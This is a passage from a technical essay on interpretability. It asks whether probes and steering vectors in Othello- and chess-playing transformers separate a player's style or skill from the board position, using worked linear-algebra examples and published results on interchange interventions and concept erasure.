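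Kumar and colleagues therefore train a second, "clean" probe on examples in which the other concept has a single value, and compare the two probes on examples where the correlation does not hold. If the ordinary probe scored 60% on those examples and the clean one 90%, the ordinary probe would be mainly at fault. If both were near chance, the activations would probably lack an encoding of the concept that this kind of probe could use.

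For Othello, the cleanest version would use pairs of games that reach the same board, with the same player to move, but come from players of different types. A probe that read only the board would have to give the same answer for both games, so it could be right about at most one of them, and the baseline is exactly 50% whatever the probe's form. This also removes the problem of the matching squares, because the two boards are identical.

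The ceiling for such pairs would be lower than usual because players who reach the same board have often made many of the same moves, and sometimes the order of those moves is almost as likely for one type as for the other. Since the generator's probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact ceiling for any set of pairs. Finding the pairs is harder because exact matches between independent games become rare as the game goes on. Researchers would have to search for other legal orders that lead to a given board. They could instead match only the number of discs near each corner, but then the remaining differences between the boards could reveal the type, and they would have to measure the floor again.

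Another option is to train the probe on one kind of case and test it on another. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) did this with language models that had to infer a hidden context from feedback on made-up words. When the models inferred the context correctly, decoders trained to identify it from some words generalized better to other words. A style probe could similarly be trained on one group of boards and tested on boards with a different pattern of discs. Success would show that the probe didn't depend on the patterns in its training set, though it might still use clues that both groups share.

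Another test needs no new games. The random games on which Baldwin ran the player-type probes have no true type, but the style generator gives every legal move some probability under every type, so Bayes' rule gives definite odds for the four types after each move. In some of these games, discs gather in one corner, which suggests one type, although the individual moves favour another. If the probe's predictions matched the odds in those games, the probe would be using evidence from the moves that the crowding doesn't show. If its predictions matched the crowding, much of its 99% accuracy on styled games probably came from the board.

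## When changing the style disturbs the board, is the fault in the model or in the probe?

If a style probe relies partly on the board, adding its weights to the activations to steer the style can also change the board. Baldwin found that the board readout broke down as soon as the style vector was added, but couldn't tell whether the model or the probe had mixed the two concepts. A short calculation shows that the probe alone could cause the breakdown.

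### The algebra of spillover

For each square, a linear board probe computes scores such as w_board · h for "occupied". Steering the style replaces h with h + α w_style, and the score becomes

w_board · (h + α w_style) = w_board · h + α (w_board · w_style).

The last term is the spillover into the readout. It depends on the dose α and the inner product of the two directions, but not on the board position, so the same style edit shifts a given square's score by the same amount in every game. If the vectors have equal length and the doses are equal, editing the square shifts the style score as much as editing the style shifts the square's score.

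A non-zero inner product looks like proof that the model stores the concepts together, but it isn't. Let a be the style and b the crowding of a corner, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Suppose that the model keeps them in separate numbers, each with some unrelated variation of variance 0.25:

h = (a, b) + noise.

Here changing the style moves only the first number, and changing the crowding moves only the second. Two common methods extract a direction for a from such activations.

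One way to find a direction for style is to subtract the average activations of one style class from those of the other. When style (a) is one unit higher, crowding (b) is on average 0.8 higher, so the difference of means points along (1, 0.8). Moving along this direction to change the style therefore also changes the crowding, by 0.8 units for each unit of style.

The other is to fit a least-squares probe. Its weights are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h, with 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and c = (1, 0.8) is the covariance of h with a. Up to a scale factor, this gives

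w = (1.25 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 1.25 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = (0.61, 0.20).

The probe uses b because the first number is only a noisy record of a, and b helps correct it. This improves the estimate but makes the probe a worse steering vector, because steering with it raises b by about a third of a unit for every unit it raises a.

For a correlation ρ and noise variance σ², the leak is

ρσ² / (1 − ρ² + σ²).

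Without noise the leak vanishes, because the first number then gives *a* exactly and *b* adds no information. With noise of variance 1 the leak is 0.59. With very heavy noise it approaches 0.8, which is the leak of the difference of means at any noise level.

The board probe has the same fault. By symmetry it points along (0.20, 0.61), so it also picks up some of the style. A style edit along (1, 0) leaves b unchanged, but it still moves the board probe's score a third as much as the style probe's. If the edit follows the style probe's direction instead, the board probe's score moves 59% as much as the style probe's, although b moves only a third as far as a. So even when a model encodes the two concepts at right angles, the steering vector, the board probe, or both can cause a disturbed board readout.

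### Directions that read and directions that write

The underlying distinction comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) separate filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter, or reading direction, is the set of weights that combines many measurements into the best estimate of a signal. A pattern, or writing direction, is how the measurements change when the signal changes. A filter also has to suppress everything else that varies, so it can differ greatly from the pattern.

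Their simplest case has the same form as h = (s + b, b) in the earlier two-number example. One channel records the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), so half of its weight falls on a channel without any signal. In another example, two conditions differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation with the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

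A style probe can thus put weight on the board for two opposite reasons. The weight may be positive, as in (0.61, 0.20), because the board is evidence about the style. A push towards the bottom left then also makes the bottom-left corner look fuller. Or the weight may be negative, as in (1, −1), to cancel the board's effect on the activations that carry the style, in which case the same push makes that corner look emptier.

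For a single concept, Haufe and colleagues convert a filter w into a pattern Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. For a two-class discriminant, this pattern is the difference of means. The conversion often helps in neural networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial features such as a timestamp to images and found the true writing direction by comparing activations with and without them. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to that direction than a classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better.

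Language models show a similar split. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment, using directions that ranged from a probe-like discriminant to the difference of means. They compared the directions at steering strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

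For style and board, however, this remedy could make the spillover worse. In the example above, the pattern for style is Σw = (1, 0.8), which leaks more than twice as much as the probe. The heartbeat in Haufe's example has nothing to do with the signal, so it averages out of the pattern. The crowding of a corner doesn't average out, because it goes with the style in the data. Sadeghi and Becker could not have detected this cost, since they measured side effects on neutral sentences and not on a concept correlated with the target. (Regressing the activations on both concepts at once would recover (1, 0), but it requires labels for both.)

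### When flipping A1 also flipped B2

Spillover also occurs in Othello, where style is not involved. In the network trained on random games, Baldwin turned the corner disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have changed the legal moves. In the board readout, the edit also turned the diagonally adjacent disc on B2 black. The network then gave a low probability to B4, a legal move that depended on B2. Its predictions were correct for the board in the readout instead of the intended one.

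The probe's directions for A1 and B2 are not orthogonal. More generally, Baldwin found that the directions for adjacent squares have higher cosine similarity than those for distant squares. For example, the direction for D3 resembles those of the squares around it, including the diagonals. According to Baldwin, the model may not give each square its own orthogonal direction, or the probe may use B2 as a weak clue to A1.

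A fault in the readout alone could not have caused the wrong prediction for B4, so the edit must have altered activations that the network uses for B2. But the steering vector could have done this even if the network stores A1 and B2 separately, just as (0.61, 0.20) actually raises b.

Some of the similarity between neighbouring squares comes from the games, not from anything the network learned. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for all the squares, the points formed a distorted version of the board's grid, and a more jumbled version appeared even for an untrained network. Random weights contain no information about which squares are neighbours, so the probe must have picked up that pattern from correlations between squares in the games. The grid was somewhat clearer for trained networks, which could mean that training adds some real overlap, or only that the probe can decode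 the board better from a trained network.

### Probes that put their weight where the network doesn't look

A probe can also fail as a steering vector by containing too much of nothing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied what happens without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions (principal components). The weight that a regression probe gives to each one is

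weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, because the probe divides by almost zero. Sampling noise is enough to supply the covariance.

They tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer trained on the output of a random process with three hidden states, where the correct probability of each state is known exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people. To test a direction in Llama, they replaced the component along that direction in one person's activations with the component from another's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. They also trained a direction on the outcomes of such swaps, as a standard of comparison.

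| Network | Probe | Error in reading | Error after intervention | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer | Best penalty | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 29° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |

The probes without a penalty read the target most accurately, but intervening with them had almost no effect on the predictions. In Llama, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. In the small transformer, a single direction with practically zero variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. That probe still read the target about ten times more accurately than the penalised one on held-out sequences, so testing on new data doesn't always expose the fault.

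If Baldwin's style probe put much of its weight on directions the network doesn't use, most of the steering vector's length would have no effect on the style. Changing the preferred corner would then take a large steering strength, which would also enlarge the unused part of the vector. That would fit the weak style edits and the collapse at higher strengths. The board probe might also put weight on the same unused directions, in which case its readout would break down while the board representation the network uses stayed intact.

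It's unclear how far this applies. The theory of Emneby and colleagues covers regression on numerical targets, whereas Baldwin trained classifiers and doesn't report whether the training included a penalty. Baldwin also had far more data per dimension, with about 600,000 positions for 512 dimensions against 8,000 prompts for 4,096. But the type is the same throughout a game, so the positions are less informative than their number suggests. The style vector did change the network's first choice in one example.

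A penalty would not solve the Othello problem by itself. In the example with a and b, it acts like extra noise in the formula for the leak, so it removes the dead weight but increases the probe's reliance on the crowding. Emneby and colleagues did not measure effects on a second, correlated concept, so we can't tell from their results how this trade-off turns out in practice.

Steering may also be weak even when the probe is not faulty. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model and found that steering was less reliable when the activation differences between matched examples pointed in different directions. In that case, no single vector approximates the behaviour well. The same could be true of a preference for corners in Othello, since the move it favours changes with the position.

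### Why the board readout recovers

Baldwin suspected that attention interfered with the full-board replacements, and it could also restore the true board after a style edit. Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads. Nanda and colleagues found heads in Othello-GPT that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. Heads in the first layer also pass on which squares have been played. After that step alone, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

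*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a large share of attention heads follow one side's moves, and that such heads appear even in a one-layer network. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a case in which attention in an early layer assembles the state of six squares from information held at three different moves. So if an edit changes only the vector for the latest move, later layers can rebuild the board from the unedited vectors.

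Edits to single discs can revert too. In an example from Li and colleagues, they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer of a network trained on random games, and the readout had returned to the true colour by the next layer. It stopped reverting when they repeated the edit in later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model. Steering one layer with probe weights changed the readout there, but the effect faded within a few layers and behaviour did not change. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted through to the output.

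Nanda and colleagues also mention self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for damage. For deleted components, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a simpler explanation than a response to damage. A later component already opposes the earlier one in normal operation, and deleting the earlier one removes that opposition. The paper doesn't establish that the same holds for added vectors, but if it does, a layer could counteract a style vector without any mechanism for detecting errors.

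The readout could recover even if the network does not correct the disturbance. Each layer has its own board probe, and Baldwin noticed that the directions for the same square differ between layers by what looks like random noise. If the style vector overlaps with the noise in one layer's probe, it would overlap less with the next layer's probe, which has different noise. The readout would then improve although the vector is still there. Applying a single board probe at every layer would test this. Baldwin did this on unedited games and found that the layer-6 probe worked about as well on early layers as those layers' own probes, but reports no such test during a style edit.

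### Four explanations and what they predict

Any explanation has to fit the fact that Baldwin's board probes were accurate across styled games, which include all four player types. If the network stores style separately, a natural change of style on a fixed board should hardly affect the readout. The edit caused massive interference, so it can't have resembled such a change.

The model may not encode style separately from the board. Its later layers might work out the favoured corner from the same activations that record which squares are full. Any vector that changes the style would then also change the board, however carefully researchers extract it. Steering the style towards the bottom left should immediately make the lower rows look fuller. As attention restores the true board, the old style should return at the same rate.

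The probe may be contaminated, meaning that the network stores style separately but the probe's direction includes some of the board. As with a shared encoding, the board readout should then change at once and the lower rows should look fuller, so the pattern of the disturbance can't distinguish the two explanations. A cleaner style vector can, because it should change the style without disturbing the board only if the encoding is separate. The recovery may also differ. Attention would remove the error in the board, but the change of style could last longer, or fade at its own rate as attention brings back evidence of the true style.

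The board may be disturbed because the added vector is too long. Any sufficiently long vector can take the activations outside the range in which the network normally operates. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such departures with three common methods, including ones that gave the right behaviour. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. The network's normalisation steps can also cause damage, because they rescale the activations to a standard size, so a very long added vector shrinks everything else, including the representation of the board. If length is the problem, a random vector of the same length should do similar damage, with no special effect on the favoured corners. Shorter vectors should do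 much less harm, and longer ones should leave too little of the board for later layers to recover.

The network may store the style and the board separately but still have a real dependence between them in later computation. It might use the style, for example, as a clue to squares whose state is hard to work out. In that case, editing the style should not change the board readout at the edited layer. The board should change in later layers, and it should keep changing for as long as the new style lasts.

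These explanations can also combine. If a probe direction only weakly affects the style, the researcher has to add more of it to change the style, which also increases the effect of any part of the direction that represents the board.

### Which predictions the Othello data test

The readout changed as soon as the vector was added, which is evidence that a dependence in later computation did not cause the initial disturbance. Such a dependence would look more like the turn edit, which changed the readout only in later layers. The recovery after the style edit also doesn't suggest that the later layers were adjusting the board to fit a new style. However, the edit may never have given them a new style to work with, since the final predictions were the ordinary ones.

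The delay after the turn edit fits both a shared encoding and a contaminated probe, because whose turn it is has little correlation with the board once the labels are "mine" and "yours". If the turn and style edits were comparable in size, the delay would also be evidence against the style edit being too large. But Baldwin doesn't give the size of the style edit, and the turn edits were made in the other network, mostly in its early layers.

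Unfamiliar positions alone don't make the network incoherent. Li and colleagues edited the network's board to positions that no legal game can reach, and its predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Those edits used many small adjustments aimed at a single square, so they provide little evidence about the effect of one long push along a style direction. At high doses, Baldwin saw similar probabilities for all moves, which is what a push that is too large should produce. We don't know whether the dose in the bottom-left example was already in that range.

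Part of the answer can be computed from the probe weights without running another game. The inner products between the four style directions and the 192 board directions determine how much a push of a given length along a style direction immediately shifts each board score. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04. If the cosines were much larger and varied by corner, the disturbance would be due to the correlation between style and board rather than the length of the push. Baldwin published the cosines between squares but not those between style and squares.

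The published examples don't show whether the fault is in the model or in the probe. A shared encoding and a contaminated probe both predict an immediate disturbance that fades, and Baldwin doesn't show the style readout during the recovery, which might have distinguished the two. The symmetry of the algebra doesn't settle the question either, because the edit to C2 changed only one square, whose direction may overlap only slightly with the style. The deciding test is to remove the board's component from the style vector and check whether the remainder can still change the player's corner.

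## Which interventions can test one concept while holding the other fixed?

An interchange intervention takes the new style from a second game, so researchers don't have to build a style vector and remove board information from it. They run the network on two inputs, a recipient and a donor, and replace part of the recipient's activations with the same part of the donor's. The edit has no strength to tune because the network computed the inserted values on a real input.

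Replacing the whole activation vector would bring the donor's board along with its style, so a test of style alone has to swap a subspace. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write this kind of swap as a sum of two projections:

h′ = P h_donor + (I − P) h_recipient.

The projection P keeps the component of an activation inside the subspace, and I − P keeps everything outside it. Suppose a network stores style and crowding as h = (s, b). Swapping the first number from a donor at (−1, −1) into a recipient at (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), which combines the donor's style with the recipient's crowding. Training games rarely combine those values, so even a perfect swap can produce activations that rarely occur in training.

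Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace. It starts with a few random perpendicular directions, swaps activations along them, and compares the network's output with the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, while the network's weights stay fixed.

If the donor's style and board always point to the same answer in the training pairs, a subspace that carries the board can fit them as well as one that carries only the style. The pairs therefore have to include cases where the two subspaces would produce different outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this with multiple-choice questions. The donor question puts the correct answer in a different position and uses different letters for the options. The model should then give the recipient's letter at the donor's position if the subspace carries the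 position, and the donor's letter if it carries the letter.

### Scoring what changes and what stays

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, made side effects part of the score. Their benchmark covers five kinds of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. For example, the recipient prompt may be "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent subspace should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the recipient is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. The scores are

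Cause = share of swaps that give the target attribute the donor's value,

Iso = share of swaps that leave the other attributes at the recipient's values,

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2.

An edit that did nothing would have a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of about 1, so the score to beat is roughly 50%. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, several methods barely reached it:

| What the edit swaps | New entities | New prompts |
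|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| A subspace found by erasing the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS adds the Iso requirement to the training objective, so it learns to leave the other attributes unchanged. Even so, it could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. None of the five supervised methods could separate these pairs, although language and continent could be separated. Correlation can't fully explain this, because Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than pairs such as country and continent.

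A low Iso score doesn't always mean that the two attributes share an encoding either. A country determines its continent, so if a model infers the continent from the country, an intervention on the country should change both answers. RAVEL counts this as a failure to isolate the country. Othello has less of this problem because a player's style doesn't determine the state of any square.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens and which subspace to swap, given a description of the attribute. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this raised the average Disentangle score from 76.0% with multi-task DAS to 84.7%. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and Iso from 77.9% to 93.9%. But for Nobel laureates and occupations, Cause did not improve, and the swaps still changed the target only about half the time.

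A method this flexible can also score well without finding the concept. The second network could have edited only when the recipient prompt was about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt to prevent this. They also tested a version that had to select tokens the same way in the donor and the recipient, as expected if the concept had a single location. The average fell to 76.9%, mainly because this version did much worse on verbs.

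*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how often swaps gave the expected output for cities in Llama 3.1. At the best layer, DAS scored 83% for continent, 64% for country and 70% for language. A variant with a nonlinear step scored 89%, 79% and 79%. The paper warns that such methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a method based on local regions of activation space peaked at 63% for country on the same model, compared with 60% for a learned mask over neurons. These studies use different models and measures, so their scores don't form a single ranking.

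An average score can also hide the fact that a subspace works only on some inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a location where swapping the supposed answer worked 78% of the time. The swap worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. C alone determines the answer on those inputs, so the subspace could have tracked only C. Likewise, an Othello subspace that tracked only crowding could appear to track style in all the games where crowding and style agree.

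### When a part does more than the whole

A learned subspace sometimes changes the output more than replacing the whole vector does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's activations, and let g measure how strongly the output responds to a change in each number. Swapping along a direction d of length one changes the output by approximately

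(g · d)(d · Δ).

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g · Δ, the approximate effect of swapping all the directions at once. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In an extreme case, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). The vectors for the two inputs differ only in the first number, and the output depends only on the second, so swapping the whole vector has no effect. But swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and g, (0.71, 0.71), has an effect of 0.5, because it adds half of the difference in the first number to the second number, which is the same for both inputs.

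This is a serious problem for correlated concepts. In styled games, a donor's crowding predicts its style well, so DAS could read the donor's crowding and write it into whatever activations control the preferred corner. The preferred corner would then change to match the donor's even if the swapped subspace didn't contain the network's estimate of style.

The effect is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole vector. Much of the excess comes from a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of actually changing the input, across fourteen models, its effect just before the output fell close to that value. Any learned subspace therefore needs to be compared with a whole-vector swap at the same location.

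### Erasing a concept can erase its neighbour

Researchers can also remove a concept from a model's activations and see which abilities disappear with it. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the component of the activations along the probe's weights, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats these steps until a new linear probe does no better than guessing.

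Suppose a network stores style and crowding as separate numbers, h = (a, b), each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first probe reads style from a, and the projection leaves (0, b). Because crowding is correlated with style, a second probe can still predict style from b, and the next projection leaves (0, 0). The procedure has erased crowding along with style, even though the network stored them separately.

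LEACE, a 2023 method for linear concept erasure, changes the activations as little as it can. For a single numerical concept and activations with mean zero, it computes

h′ = h − c (w · h)/(w · c),

where w holds the weights of the least-squares probe and c is the covariance of the activations with the concept. In the example, w = (1, 0) and c = (1, 0.8), so the result is (0, b − 0.8a). No linear probe can now find the style. However, the activations can predict only 36% of the variance in crowding, when before they gave it exactly.

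If a linear probe can't recover a from the activations, the activations must be uncorrelated with a. They can then predict at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in b, so no other erasure method could preserve more. This limit comes from the correlation in the games and holds regardless of how the network stores the two concepts. A less accurate board readout after erasing style is therefore no evidence that the two concepts share an encoding.

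Fitting the erasure on a sample in which style and crowding are uncorrelated fixes this, because then c = (1, 0) and LEACE removes only the first number. On ordinary games, where the two are correlated, a probe could still guess the style from the crowding that remains. Removing the network's stored style is therefore a different goal from preventing every probe from predicting it.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on a correlated concept, so removing what the probe uses can leave some of the target concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy everything the main task needs. This applies to the earlier example of a maximum-margin probe that gave crowding 1.25 times the weight of style. Projecting out the probe's weights removes the combination s + 1.25b and leaves 1.25s − b. In the half of the games with an obvious style, the sign of that remainder still reveals the style.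 A second projection would remove the remainder, along with all remaining information about crowding.

Even removing a carefully estimated subspace may leave the concept readable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) projected out subspaces built from averages over languages, or from pairs of translations, and found that a text's language was still linearly decodable. RAVEL found a related problem with the erasure method in the table. The method searched for a subspace whose removal would hide the attribute, but swapping that subspace did about as well as doing nothing.

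Erasure would still be a useful test for Othello if it succeeded. Suppose a position has four legal moves, each the favourite of a different player type. A network that had lost only its estimate of the player's style should give each of these moves a probability of 0.25 and keep illegal moves near zero.

### Correcting the directions by their overlaps

If two steering directions overlap, a push along one also moves the activations along the other. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, correct for this with the Gram matrix G, the table of inner products between all the directions. If the columns of D are the directions and r lists the desired movement along each one, the corrected edit is

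h′ = h + D G⁻¹ r.

The component along each direction then changes by exactly the amount in r. For two directions d₁ and d₂ of length one with inner product g, adding (d₁ − g d₂)/(1 − g²) raises the component along d₁ by one and leaves the component along d₂ unchanged, because the added vector is perpendicular to d₂.

Pan and colleagues steered a small Llama model towards one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice, when it answered questions about the climate. A language model judged which answer, steered or unsteered, put more emphasis on each value, and a score of 50% means no change. The net effect is the score for the target value minus the average score for the other three.

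| Directions | Correction | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences between prompts | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Average differences between prompts | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Main axis of those differences | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Main axis of those differences | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

Most of the main rise in the net score, from 5.9 to 14.0 points, came from reducing the emphasis on the other values, which the uncorrected edit had left almost unchanged. This may suit someone who wants an answer to focus on one value, but it doesn't hold the others fixed. The last row shows a smaller improvement in the net score but better isolation, at least on average.

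Correlated concepts can produce this kind of overcorrection. In the earlier example, where separate numbers represented style and crowding, the differences of means pointed along (1, 0.8) for style and (0.8, 1) for crowding. The corrected style vector is a multiple of (1, −0.8), so for the same change in style, it lowers crowding by as much as the original raised it.

The correction works when D contains the directions along which the network reads the concepts. If h = (s + b, b), those directions are (1, −1) for s and (0, 1) for b. The corrected vector for s is then (1, 0), and adding it to h changes s without changing b. Differences of means are usually closer to the directions along which the network writes the concepts. The correction may still have helped in the climate study because it removed a large component that the differences of means shared, which held 70.8% of their variance.

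For Othello, one would put the board probe's directions in D and request no movement along them. The corrected style vector would be the part of the original that is perpendicular to all of those directions. It couldn't change the probe's readout at the edited layer, so a stable readout would no longer be evidence that the board had stayed the same. With the two noisy probes from the earlier example, the corrected vector lowers crowding by a third of a unit for each unit of style, while the crowding probe's readout doesn't change. To test whether the board had stayed the same, one would have to use the network's legal moves instead.

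If the corrected vector failed to change the preferred corner, that might be simply because the original vector was poor. In the climate study, one corrected direction for social justice had a net effect of −5.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that correcting a direction can't add a signal it lacks.

### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Changing the model can also reduce the overlaps. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalised the squared inner products between the features of a sparse autoencoder. They inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and then fine-tuned the model around it.

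Their theorem limits how far the result of an edit can differ from an ideal edit that changes one feature alone. Let μ be the mean squared inner product between different features, and let δ be the amount added to one of the m features. The squared difference in the output probabilities, averaged over the choice of feature, is at most

½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (m − 1) μ.

Z holds the values of the features, G is their Gram matrix, and A describes how they determine the output. The first term is the interference present before the edit, and the second is the interference the edit adds. Both would be zero if all the features were orthogonal, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

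Miller and colleagues also derive a simpler bound in which both terms shrink with μ, but it assumes that the active features vary independently. Correlation can make the first term larger for the same overlaps. Suppose two features each overlap a third by g and have variance σ². Their combined interference has variance 2g²σ² if they are independent and 4g²σ² if they always take the same value.

Miller and colleagues tested the method by swapping features in word problems. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624. They tested swaps of 12 first-name features on 3,960 problems, and report that the penalty made interventions more isolated without reducing the model's performance in mathematics. But a person's name has little to do with the answer to a sum, so this is an easier case than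 style and board. The method also alters the model, so it can help build more editable networks but doesn't test how an existing one stores its concepts.

### A proposed style swap for Othello

The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would pair games from Baldwin's style-trained network, for instance a top-left recipient with a bottom-right donor. The games in each pair would have the same number of moves and the same player to move, and the two types would favour different legal moves on the recipient's board.

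At a chosen layer, the researcher would swap the activations in a candidate style subspace at every move so far, because swapping only at the latest move would let attention bring back the recipient's style from earlier ones. Three dimensions might be enough, since three numbers can express the relative odds of four types, but larger subspaces would be worth trying too. DAS could learn the subspace by matching the model's output after the swap to the probabilities the generator would give a bottom-right player on the recipient's board. Because this target is fixed, training would not reward making the effect as large as possible.

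| What the edit swaps | Preferred corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recipient's | Recipient's |
| The whole layer, at every move | Donor's | Donor's |
| Style subspace, if the encoding is separate | Donor's | Recipient's |
| Style subspace, if the encoding is shared | Shifts towards the donor's | Shift as well |
| Random subspace of equal size | Recipient's | Recipient's |

The result in the second row is guaranteed, because later layers receive only the swapped layer's output and so must produce the donor's predictions. Exchanging the two games also allows the reverse test, where the board changes and the style should stay the same.

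The random subspace is a weak control on its own. Three random dimensions out of 512 contain on average about 0.6% of the squared difference between the games, so swapping them should do almost nothing. A stricter control would run the same search with the donors' player types shuffled. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) scores the transfer of its DAS subspaces on a scale from the success rate of a random subspace to the success rate on the type of case used for training. A similar scale would make results from different layers of the Othello network easier to compare.

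The test needs a suitable way to score whether the model predicts legal moves. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the board in Othello-GPT and counted every move with a probability above 0.01 as a predicted legal move. Errors were close to zero on 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares at once, but they searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each position. In styled games with more than 20 legal moves, their threshold would miss legal moves because every move except the favourite has a probability below 0.01. The total probability on illegal moves would be a safer measure, and the researcher should fix all settings before testing.

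A subspace that carries only a summary of crowding could still pass if the network keeps that summary separate from the individual squares. The final test should therefore use pairs of games in which different player types reach the same board. A crowding subspace would have the same value in both games, so swapping it would do nothing. Swapping a subspace that carries evidence from the order of the moves would shift the preference by an amount predictable from Bayes' rule.

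If no small subspace worked, the style might be stored nonlinearly or at another layer. Testing larger subspaces could help explain the failure. In RAVEL, larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. If the Othello preference transferred only when the subspace was large enough to transfer the donor's legal moves too, and this happened at every layer, a shared encoding would become the more likely explanation.

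## Do models trained on chess games keep a player's skill apart from the position?

Baldwin had to add a playing style to the Othello games because random games have none, but human chess games already vary in skill. Strong and weak players choose different moves and so reach different positions. Skill is therefore correlated with position, much as a preference for corners correlates style with the board in Othello. Chess sites also record each player's Elo rating, an estimate of playing strength, which can serve as the label for a skill probe.

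### Reading the position and the rating from one network

Karvonen produced the first result of this kind. Li and colleagues had also trained an Othello network on human games, but it performed poorly, and Karvonen suspected that its 132,921 games were too few. For chess, Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks receive a game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. The input doesn't describe the board or the rules. After training, 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. It wasn't replaying memorized games, since all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

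To read the position, Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to choose among 13 options, which were empty or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side. The labels distinguish "mine" from "yours", as in Othello. For skill, a first probe predicted White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Even the random network's error was this small because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of predicting whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, leaving out players in between.

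| Network | Squares read correctly | Skill read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

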